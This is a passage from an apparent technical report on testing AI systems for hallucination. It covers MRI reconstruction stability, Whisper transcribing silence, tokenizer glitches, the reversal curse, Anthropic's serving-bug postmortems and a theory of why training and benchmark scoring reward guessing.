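Suppose the two-pixel scanner also gives a second reading, equal to a thousandth of the difference between the pixels. The image (5, 5) now gives readings of 10 and 0, and (9, 1) gives 10 and 0.008. A network can tell them apart only if it changes each pixel by 4 units when the second reading changes by 0.008, an amount 500 times smaller. If the noise is also around 0.008, the network will sometimes add a spot to healthy tissue and sometimes remove a real one. A network that ignores the second reading and always produces (5, 5) is stable but misses every spot.

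Gottschling, Antun and colleagues proved in *The troublesome kernel* (2020) that any method that accurately recovers two images whose difference is almost invisible to the scanner must be unstable, and that some inputs will give false positives and false negatives. Better training can't remove this conflict between accuracy and stability, but taking more readings can.

Buğday and colleagues tested two widely used networks, a U-Net and E2E-VarNet, on knee and brain scans from fastMRI, a public collection. For each scan, they searched for a tiny change to the raw readings that would make the network add a short white line to the middle of the image without altering the rest. They compared the images before and after the change using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and falls as their contrast and structure diverge. Simple images computed directly from the readings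 hardly changed, with an average SSIM of 1.00. The U-Net's brain images fell to 0.68, with distortions well beyond the line. E2E-VarNet's brain images changed less, with an SSIM of 0.98, but its knee images also showed large distortions.

The team next tried to detect the altered scans by comparing each network's image with one from an older method. Three standard quality scores were almost the same for altered and unaltered scans, so none could be used to tell them apart.

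Buğday and colleagues conclude that ordinary noise could easily produce such errors. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they searched for the most damaging change and never measured how often random noise has the same effect. Gottschling and colleagues showed that the chance is above zero, but it could still be very small. Earlier studies also disagree on whether networks are less stable than older methods. The attack is still useful for comparing two candidate networks, and it needs no reference image.

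Iagaru and colleagues propose a check that could work on a patient's own scan. It searches a collection of realistic images for those that fit the scan's readings and measures how far apart they are. In the two-pixel case, (5, 5) and (9, 1) differ by 4 units per pixel, so a spot of that size may be invented. If all the realistic images that fit, including the network's, were within 1 unit of each other, the network could not have invented a spot of 4 units. But the measured range doesn't account for a rare tumour that appears in none of the collection's images, and a network trained on similar images is most likely to go wrong in such cases.

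### Average quality or diagnostic task

Researchers disagree about which evidence should decide whether a reconstruction method is good enough to approve. Many papers report average image-quality scores such as SSIM or the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is based on the mean squared error and measured in decibels. These scores are easy to compute, repeatable, and usable on any image. Kc and colleagues consider them suitable for older methods, whose faults tend to affect the whole image.

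They are poor at finding a small local error. Take an image of 512 by 512 pixels with a mean squared error of 100. Now remove a lesion of 8 by 8 pixels that was 50 units brighter than its surroundings. The mean squared error rises by

$$\frac{64 \times 50^2}{512^2} \approx 0.6$$

and the PSNR drops by less than 0.03 decibels. No one would notice such a change in a table of results, though the patient's tumour is gone.

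Kc and colleagues found the same weakness in their four brain scans. The percentages below come from only 196 patches.

| Reconstruction method | Share of readings used | Average SSIM | Patches flagged by sFRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | nearly all | 0.96 | 1.0% |
| Standard formula | half | 0.95 | 11.2% |
| Standard formula | a third | 0.92 | 30.6% |
| Neural network (U-Net) | a third | 0.93 | 21.9% |
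| Older method with a built-in preference for smooth areas | a third | 0.93 | 21.4% |

The network's images have an SSIM only 0.03 below that of the nearly complete scan, but about 20 times as many flagged patches. The network also did no better than the older method, which had no training data. In the CT experiment, a newer network scored more than 2 decibels higher in PSNR than the first on the sharper images, but sFRC flagged slightly more of its patches. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms could explain the increase.

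Granstedt and colleagues favour testing how well disease can be detected in reconstructed images. Radiologists, or software standing in for them, look for a disease in images of patients whose diagnosis is known, and the tester counts how often they are right. This measures what matters to the patient, and a hallucination that misleads nobody doesn't count against the reconstruction method. It also allows that an imperfect network may still be better than current practice.

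Kc and colleagues object that such a study covers only the task it sets, although two of them, Prabhat Kc and Aldo Badano, also wrote the review with Granstedt. A network could pass a test for liver tumours and still draw air where there is fat. They state in their sFRC paper that it does not represent FDA policy. The two positions fit together fairly well. Approval for a stated use should rest mainly on a study of that use, with a patch-by-patch check to find errors the study was not designed to catch. Average scores are good enough for discarding weak candidates early.

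### Sentences in the silence

Speech recognition also lacks evidence when nobody is talking. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, processes a stretch of sound and then writes text token by token, using the sound and the words it has already written. During a pause, the sound provides little evidence about the next word, so the text depends mostly on what was common in the training data.

Allison Koenecke and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2024 with *Careless Whisper*. The year before, they had run about 13,000 short recordings through Whisper. The recordings came from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) recounts that about 1% of the transcripts contained invented content, and roughly 38% of those inventions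 were potentially harmful. Some described violence, some made up names, relationships or illnesses, and others suggested a false source, such as a video presenter thanking viewers.

Transcripts of recordings with long pauses contained more hallucinations. Long pauses are a symptom of aphasia, so the people who already had the most trouble making themselves understood were more likely to have transcripts containing things they never said.

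The usual measure of accuracy overlooks this fault. Word error rate is

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words actually spoken. An invented ten-word sentence in a 1,000-word consultation adds only one percentage point, the same as ten harmless slips. For a silent recording, $N$ is zero and the rate is undefined, so a standard test set has no place for such clips. Testing on them is simple, however. The correct transcript is empty, and any text at all is a hallucination.

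Whisper often invents text for clips that contain no speech. In a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues, its large-v3 version did so for 40.3% of such clips, often producing subtitle phrases or repeated acknowledgements. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% for the same version on a different set of clips. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on which sounds the tester picks. Neither figure measures how often Whisper invents text in normal use, where most of a recording is speech.

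Aparin and colleagues partly fixed the problem without retraining Whisper. Activity in the part of the model that processes sound differs between clips that lead to invented text and clips that don't. Shifting that activity cut the rate of invented text to 27.3% for large-v3, and from 72.6% to 14.1% for a smaller version, with slightly more errors on real speech. A simpler precaution is to run a speech detector first and transcribe only the parts that contain a voice, although the detector can cut off someone who speaks quietly.

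Other products can inherit this fault from Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on Whisper-generated transcripts. A good provenance record would show such training. Buyers could model their own test set on the paper's, which has 1,810 clips of room tone, music and other sounds without speech.

There is much less evidence on other systems. *MECAT* (2025), a benchmark for models that describe audio, includes several general models' responses to two clips without speech. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B reported a voice saying "I'm gonna be a daddy" in one and "you" in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the later Qwen3-Omni-Flash correctly reported no speech in either. Two clips are too few to rank the models, but they show that the fault is not limited to Whisper and that some models avoid it at least some of the time.

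A reader can check a doubtful sentence in a transcript only if the recording still exists. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that Nabla's medical transcription tool, which is built on Whisper, erased the original audio for data safety reasons. A clinic that deletes its recordings to protect patients' privacy could first have someone compare a random sample of them, including some with long pauses, with the transcripts.

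## Checking the text encoding, the architecture and the serving software

Software between a patient and a radiologist can change what the radiologist sees in a scan. Similarly, one program splits the user's text into tokens before a language model receives it, and another picks the tokens of the answer. Faults in either program can cause wrong answers even if the training text was accurate, and so can the way developers train the model to predict text.

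### Letters the model never receives

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into pieces called tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together. Suppose a tokenizer splits "DEEPSEEK" into D, EEP, SEE and K. The model receives four numbers, one for each token. Each number selects an embedding, a list of values that represents the token inside the network. The four numbers don't show that the word contains four Es.

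To count the Es in one step, the model must have learned that the tokens EEP and SEE contain two each, which ordinary text rarely mentions. If it first writes "D, E, E, P, S, E, E, K", each letter becomes a separate token. The model then only has to recall the spelling of short pieces and count items already in the text. Many newer models do this unprompted because their developers trained them to "think", or write out intermediate steps, before answering.

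The best-known example is counting the Rs in "strawberry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, which splits the word into "str", "raw" and "berry", often miscounted Rs in a test of 7,790 words. By November 2025 the leading chatbots answered the strawberry question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that a misspelling or a made-up word could still lead them to a wrong answer. The examples were hand-picked, so they don't give an error rate. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question, which would make the question useless as a test.

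*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion weights. One task was to give the length of a word. Without thinking, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With thinking, it fell from 100% to 75%. Longer words take more tokens, so length alone may explain part of the drop. A fairer test compares English words with random strings of the same lengths, which tokenizers split into smaller pieces that reveal more about the letters. Of the 197 comparisons, 25 showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those.

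*CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy in counting a letter depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer split the word. Thinking doesn't always help. In the tests by Larni and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2% of the time without thinking and 88.6% with it. The best of the eight models tested was right only 6.75% of the time when asked for the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words.

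A tester should therefore use made-up words and realistic codes, whose letters a simple program can count. Where exact characters matter, as in part numbers, it is safer to have such a program count them in the finished product too.

### Tokens the model hardly saw in training

Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a smaller collection of text than the one they use to train the model. A string that is common in the first collection and nearly absent from the second gets its own token, but the model has almost no chance to learn what that token means. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call such tokens under-trained. These tokens are also known as glitch tokens, and the most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

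A single document can be enough to create odd tokens. Land and Bartolo traced several in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to one file of Wordle solutions that included Swiss German words. Merging also leaves fragments as tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer has a token for the username "TheNitromeFan" and another for "TheNitrome", which rarely appears on its own.

Models that share a tokenizer show how much the mismatch matters:

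| Model | Text behind the tokenizer | Under-trained tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | same as the model's training text | 10 of 993 tested |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's, not its own | 178 of 993 tested |
| GPT-2 XL | chosen for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's, not its own | 200 of 999 tested |

The effects range from obvious to hard to spot. Some OpenAI models older than GPT-4o replaced such a string with another and then could not tell the two apart, while others repeated themselves endlessly. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example. A model correctly described "fort awesome" as a library of icons, but when the name was written as "fortawesome", which is a single token, it described a game about building forts.

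Land and Bartolo's scan finds these tokens from the model's weights:

1. Convert each token to text and back. If the result is a different token, ordinary input can never produce the original, so set it aside. Also set aside tokens that contain only part of a character.
2. Score the remaining tokens by how untrained their embeddings look.
3. Take the most suspicious 2% and prompt the model to repeat them. Confirm a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1%.

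The score depends on the design. Many models have separate embeddings for reading and writing tokens. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, so the reading embedding of a token that never appears drifts towards zero. A very short embedding is therefore suspicious. Other models use one set of embeddings for both purposes. For these, the tester averages the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, into a reference $u$, and measures how far the direction of each embedding $E_i$ is from it:

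$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\lVert E_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

A value near zero means that the token resembles the unused ones.

Land and Bartolo checked the scores against OLMo, whose training text is public, and found that they closely tracked how often each token had appeared. By testing only the top 2% of tokens, they found about nine in ten of those that failed when they tested the whole vocabulary. In most models, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained. The scan takes little compute, so developers can use it after a small trial run, while they can still change the tokenizer. *MUTANT* (2025) used a similar scan to compare two tokenizers, with dummy tokens that never occurred in training as the reference.

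Tang and colleagues report much higher rates, from 12% to 20% of the vocabulary in ten models. They asked each model to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token, and classed a token as a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks. Their rates therefore include ordinary letter-counting errors. But in five models, 71% of a sample of these glitch tokens also caused at least one failure when the models had to copy text, complete code or answer questions about a name.

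Removing a faulty token by deleting the merge rule that creates it can damage longer words. Deleting the rule for "rastructure", for example, also broke "Infrastructure". Tang and colleagues instead leave the tokenizer unchanged and replace each faulty token with an equivalent sequence of well-trained ones just before the text reaches the model. This fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average, but accuracy on the copying, coding and question tasks rose only from 45% to 68%.

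Scanning the embeddings requires the weights, which buyers of commercial models don't have. They can still ask the model to repeat product names, database fields and other unusual strings from their own records, and compare its output with the originals character by character.

### Facts that work in only one direction

A model can store a fact and still be unable to answer a question about it. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-3 (training it further) on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For some of the invented people, the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. Each group had 30 facts, each written in 30 different ways.

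| Order in training | Accuracy, question in the same order | Accuracy, question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the question gave the description, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. The team also found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity only 33% of the time when given one of those parents. The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in its training text.

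The cause is probably next-token training. The sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" teaches the model to predict "Bob" after "Alice", but it never has to predict "Alice" after "Bob". Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved the consequence for a highly simplified one-layer network. If $s(a \mid b)$ is the score for answering $a$ when asked who Bob's wife is, then after training on the forward facts alone

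$$s(\text{Alice} \mid \text{Bob}) - s(a' \mid \text{Bob}) = 0$$

for every other wife $a'$ in the data. The network can't tell which wife is Bob's. Adding sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", changed this in the theory. It also raised the accuracy of a real model with a billion weights from near zero to as much as 50%.

Other remedies train the model in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Another method hides words and trains the model to restore them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this works only if the hidden words sometimes include the name that the reversed question asks for; otherwise, accuracy was zero. The models' internal activity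 suggested that the models had stored the two directions as separate facts.

For well-known facts, the gap is now much smaller. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the part of the article that leads up to it. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original order and 74% in reverse. Thinking reduced the gap from about 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers they failed to produce.

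These results fit the 2023 experiment. Facts on Wikipedia probably appear elsewhere in the training text in the other order, while the invented facts did not. Fine-tuning a model on a company's own records is closer to the 2023 case. If every record reads "Part 4471 is the inlet valve of the X20 pump", the model may give the wrong number when asked for the pump's inlet valve. Rewording the question is unlikely to help, since Calderon and colleagues found that phrasing had no significant effect. Such an error would usually count as a confabulation even though the model has stored the fact.

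The company can check by asking the model about important facts in both directions. If the model gets the reversed questions wrong, the company can add records in the other order or put the relevant record in the prompt, since GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact it had just read.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

A model's answers can also get worse while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs these models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

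The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to a model called Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take inputs of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers raised this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected more severely, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September. Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers.

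The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the TPU servers. A feature meant to speed up the software sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September. Anthropic doesn't report what share of requests was affected, but says a "small subset" of users might have seen such characters.

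The third fault was in the step that picks the next token. Claude's software ranks the possible tokens and keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 99%. It then picks one at random, favoring the more probable ones. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, moved some operations to a more precise 32-bit format. The 16-bit format rounds 0.4010 and 0.4004 to the same value, while the 32-bit format keeps them distinct. Two parts of the program could therefore rank different tokens first, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list.

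Anthropic had noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for some models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but did not publish the share of requests affected.

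A missing token can turn a correct answer into a confident error. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% as the capital of Australia and "Sydney" 8%. If the software loses "Canberra", the remaining 10% is scaled up to 100%, and the probability of "Sydney" rises to 80%. Anthropic doesn't report an error of this kind, but the mechanism allows it.

### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, checked answers by hand and released changes to small groups first. The benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because they were too noisy. If a model normally scores 80% on 1,000 questions, a new sample of questions typically shifts the score by about 1.3 points by chance. A fault that spoils 0.8% of answers lowers the score by less than a point.

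Users' complaints didn't point to one cause, because each fault had different symptoms and affected each platform differently. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the routine change made that day.

Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens, which is slightly slower, and did more of the calculation in 32-bit numbers. It added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system and to build better tools for investigating complaints. The account is Anthropic's own, so outsiders can't check the figures.

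In April 2026 the company published a second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the servers that run the model were working properly, and the problems came from three changes to the product around it:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of thinking to make answers faster. It reversed this deliberate trade-off on 7 April after users complained.
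- On 26 March, it introduced a feature meant to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words or fewer. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

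Human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the deletion bug. An unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. Anthropic now wants more staff to use the public version and runs broader tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions.

### Running the same prompts everywhere

The most direct check on serving software is to send the same prompts through every combination of chip and software version. It is better to compare the probabilities for the next token, given identical preceding text, than to compare finished answers, because a harmless rounding difference may change one token and so alter the text that follows. The tester should also compare the list of tokens that remains after the selection step, where Anthropic's third fault occurred, and repeat the test with different batch sizes.

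If two fast versions disagree, a slower exact implementation can show which is wrong. For token selection, this can be a plain program that sorts every probability. Anthropic's engineers used a similar comparison when they reproduced their bug, with the code giving correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU. Two fast versions that agree may still share a fault, so the exact version is worth running on a sample even when nothing looks wrong.

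These tests can miss a routing error, which appears only in live traffic. To catch one, a developer can keep sending a fixed set of prompts with known answers through the public service. If a fault affects a share $f$ of requests, the number needed for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

At the first fault's initial rate of 0.8%, this is about 370 requests. Each should start a new conversation, because follow-up messages tend to reach the same server. On Google's cloud service, where the fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests, it would have taken at least 750,000. A fault can also go unnoticed if the answer still looks normal, so the best prompts have a single exact answer that even a small fault would spoil.

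Customers can run the same check, and should run it through the product they use, because prompts sent directly to the model would have missed all three faults of 2026. Any test made up of single questions would also have missed the deletion bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

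## Checking whether training and scoring reward guessing

A language model can have accurate training text, a suitable tokenizer and working servers and still invent a birthday. Kalai and colleagues, who created the "PGGB" test, give two reasons. Pretraining pushes a model to state specific facts even when it had no way to learn them, and the usual way of scoring tests rewards guessing over admitting doubt. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint released seven months earlier, made most of the same argument. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI.

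### From judging text to writing it

The argument about pretraining starts with judging whether a text is valid, which is a simpler task than writing one. Plausible texts, such as statements of people's birthdays, are either valid or errors. Half of a test's examples come from the training text, which the theory assumes has no errors, and the other half are picked at random from the errors. The task is to tell the two halves apart.

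A language model can do this without further training, because it assigns a probability to every text. The tester counts a text as "valid" if its probability is above a threshold of one divided by the number of possible errors, and as an "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that does badly at this task must also write errors:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

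The symbols mean the following:

- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid texts and of errors.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Let $T$ be the set of texts above the threshold, $\hat p(T)$ the total probability that the model gives them, and $p(T)$ their total share of the training distribution. Then $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$.

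The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold makes up $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal E|$. Each such misjudgement therefore adds at least twice its share of the test to the rate at which the model writes errors.

Below the threshold, the misjudged texts are the valid ones. Twice their weight in the test equals $p(B)$, the share of the training distribution that lies below the threshold. The model must give all texts below the threshold a total probability of at least $p(B) - \delta$. Valid texts can take up at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of that, since there are at most $|\mathcal V|$ of them, each with probability at most $1/|\mathcal E|$. The rest must go to errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

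Nothing in the proof depends on how the model is built. It applies to any system that assigns probabilities to texts.

### One unknown birthday

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model has to state one. Only one of the 365 possible answers is correct. With no evidence favoring any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365.

The threshold is 1/364, so every date falls below it and the model judges all of them to be errors. It is right about the wrong dates, which make up half the test, and wrong about the true date, which makes up the other half. So $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No text lies above the threshold, which makes $\delta$ zero. The bound is

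$$2 \times \tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{364} - 0 = 0.99725$$

The true error rate is 364/365, or 0.99726, so in this case the bound is almost exact.

The bound can also be very loose. If the model always answers "15 June" and is always wrong, $\delta$ rises to 1 and the bound drops to zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate, and that minimum is high only when the model is calibrated.

A model that always replies "I don't know" shows why calibration matters. It never errs, because that reply counts as valid. But if the training text always states a date, the model isn't imitating that text, since it puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs there. Again $\delta$ is 1 and the bound falls just below zero, so an error rate of zero doesn't contradict it.

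Pretraining works against this escape. The loss in pretraining is the average of $-\ln \hat p(x)$ over the training text. Suppose a developer multiplies the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor $s$, then rescales so that all probabilities add up to one. The loss becomes

$$L(s) = L(1) - p(T)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(T)\bigr)$$

and its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(T) - p(T)$, which has the size $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a slight change in $s$ lowers the loss. Training should find such a simple improvement by itself, so a well-trained model ends up with a small $\delta$.

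Post-training has other goals. In OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which the preprint reproduces, the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that uses rewards. The theorem implies that a model must lose some of this kind of calibration if it is to rarely err on facts it could not learn.

### Facts that appear only once

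Real training text contains many birthdays, and the model can memorise those that appear in it. Alan Turing devised a method that can estimate how often a new statement will be about someone whose birthday hasn't appeared. Suppose ten statements in the text give someone's birthday. Four are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and three come from obituaries of different people. The three birthdays from the obituaries appear only once each, so the singleton rate is three in ten, or 30%. Turing's method therefore estimates a 30% chance that the next such statement will be about someone new.

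Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts that follow no pattern, so that knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with another's. If $\mathrm{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ the number of training examples and $m$ the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, then with a probability of at least 99%

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt N}$$

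The constants are the same in the preprint and in *Nature*. Kalai and colleagues give the proof in a supplement, where the allowance for chance is $6\ln(3N/\gamma)/\sqrt N$ and $\gamma$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With $\gamma$ at 1%, the part of the numerator that doesn't depend on $N$ is $6\ln 300$, or 34.2, which they round up to 35.

That allowance is large unless there is a lot of data. The table assumes a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration.

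| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

With enough data, the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is close to the singleton rate. The supplement describes an algorithm that memorises every birthday it has seen and guesses all others uniformly at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

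Adding "I don't know" examples to the training text doesn't remove the problem. The theorem already allows for such examples, and a calibrated model will abstain only about as often as they appear in the text. The model also can't learn from the text which people to abstain on, except those the text mentions.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. This is easy to misread, because the formula divides by the number of statements, which is larger than the number of different facts. In the example of ten statements, three of the five people appear once, so the formula uses 30% (three of ten statements) rather than 60% (three of five facts). The predicted errors also fall mainly on people who never appear. Those who appear once only help to estimate how many others are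 missing.

To use the bound, a tester needs the training text and must recognise the same fact in different wordings. The theory assumes each fact is written only one way. A developer can still roughly judge which subjects are at risk. Einstein's birthday and the capitals of countries appear often in training text, and models seldom get them wrong. A date from an obituary or a detail from the minutes of a town meeting may appear once or not at all.

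A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, such as publishers' pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low, yet invented references have been a prominent problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store such details less reliably than a database would.

### Tests of the singleton rate

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. As the share of monofacts (their word for facts that appear once) rose from near zero, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0%, as the theory predicts.

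Miao and Kearns also tried to break the link by making the model miscalibrated on purpose. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the collection, cut the hallucination rate by half in some cases. The effect was greatest where many facts appeared only once. This agrees with the theorem, in which a larger $\delta$ lowers the minimum error rate, but a lower minimum doesn't guarantee fewer errors. They found that the direction of the miscalibration mattered as well as its size.

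The repeated examples are an exception to the usual advice to remove duplicates. But the collection had only around 5,000 examples, and the researchers controlled how often each fact appeared, so the result does not justify repeating random documents in a large training set. It supports the theory in the setting the theory describes, but it does not show how well the singleton rate predicts errors in a commercial model.

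### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess

Pretraining explains why a model tends to guess. Post-training is supposed to correct that tendency. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the preprint, Vempala (2025) said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. He and his colleagues think scoring is the obstacle.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $q$ of being right therefore earns $q$ points on average by guessing. Even a blind guess at a birthday, with $q = 1/365$, scores higher on average than saying "I don't know".

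Suppose two models can each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. The first abstains on the remaining 60, while the second guesses and gets 6 of them right. The second model scores 46% and the first 40%, even though the second gave 54 wrong answers and the first gave none. A developer who selects the model with the higher score would therefore choose the one that hallucinates.

The remedy is to charge for errors. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and abstaining still scores zero, a guess is worth

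$$q - (1-q)L$$

This is above zero only when $q$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. To make a model answer only when it is more than $t$ likely to be right, the penalty must therefore be

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. The preprint gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a misprint, since a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile from 67% confidence. In the example with two models, the careful model still scores 40 points with a penalty of 1, and the guesser scores −8.

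Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school and university entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. Otherwise, the question doesn't show whether the tester wants a best guess or only confident answers. For example, the question could state that a correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect answer scores −1, so the model should abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right.

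To see how common right-or-wrong scoring is, the team examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025, including GPQA (hard science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another language model grade answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

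Measuring confidence separately doesn't necessarily fix this. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but a model that answers every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% has a calibration error of zero, even though every answer will mislead a user who ignores the percentage.

### One model that abstains and one that guesses

Two of OpenAI's own models show the effect on a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first gave the models each question alone, then added an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

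| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

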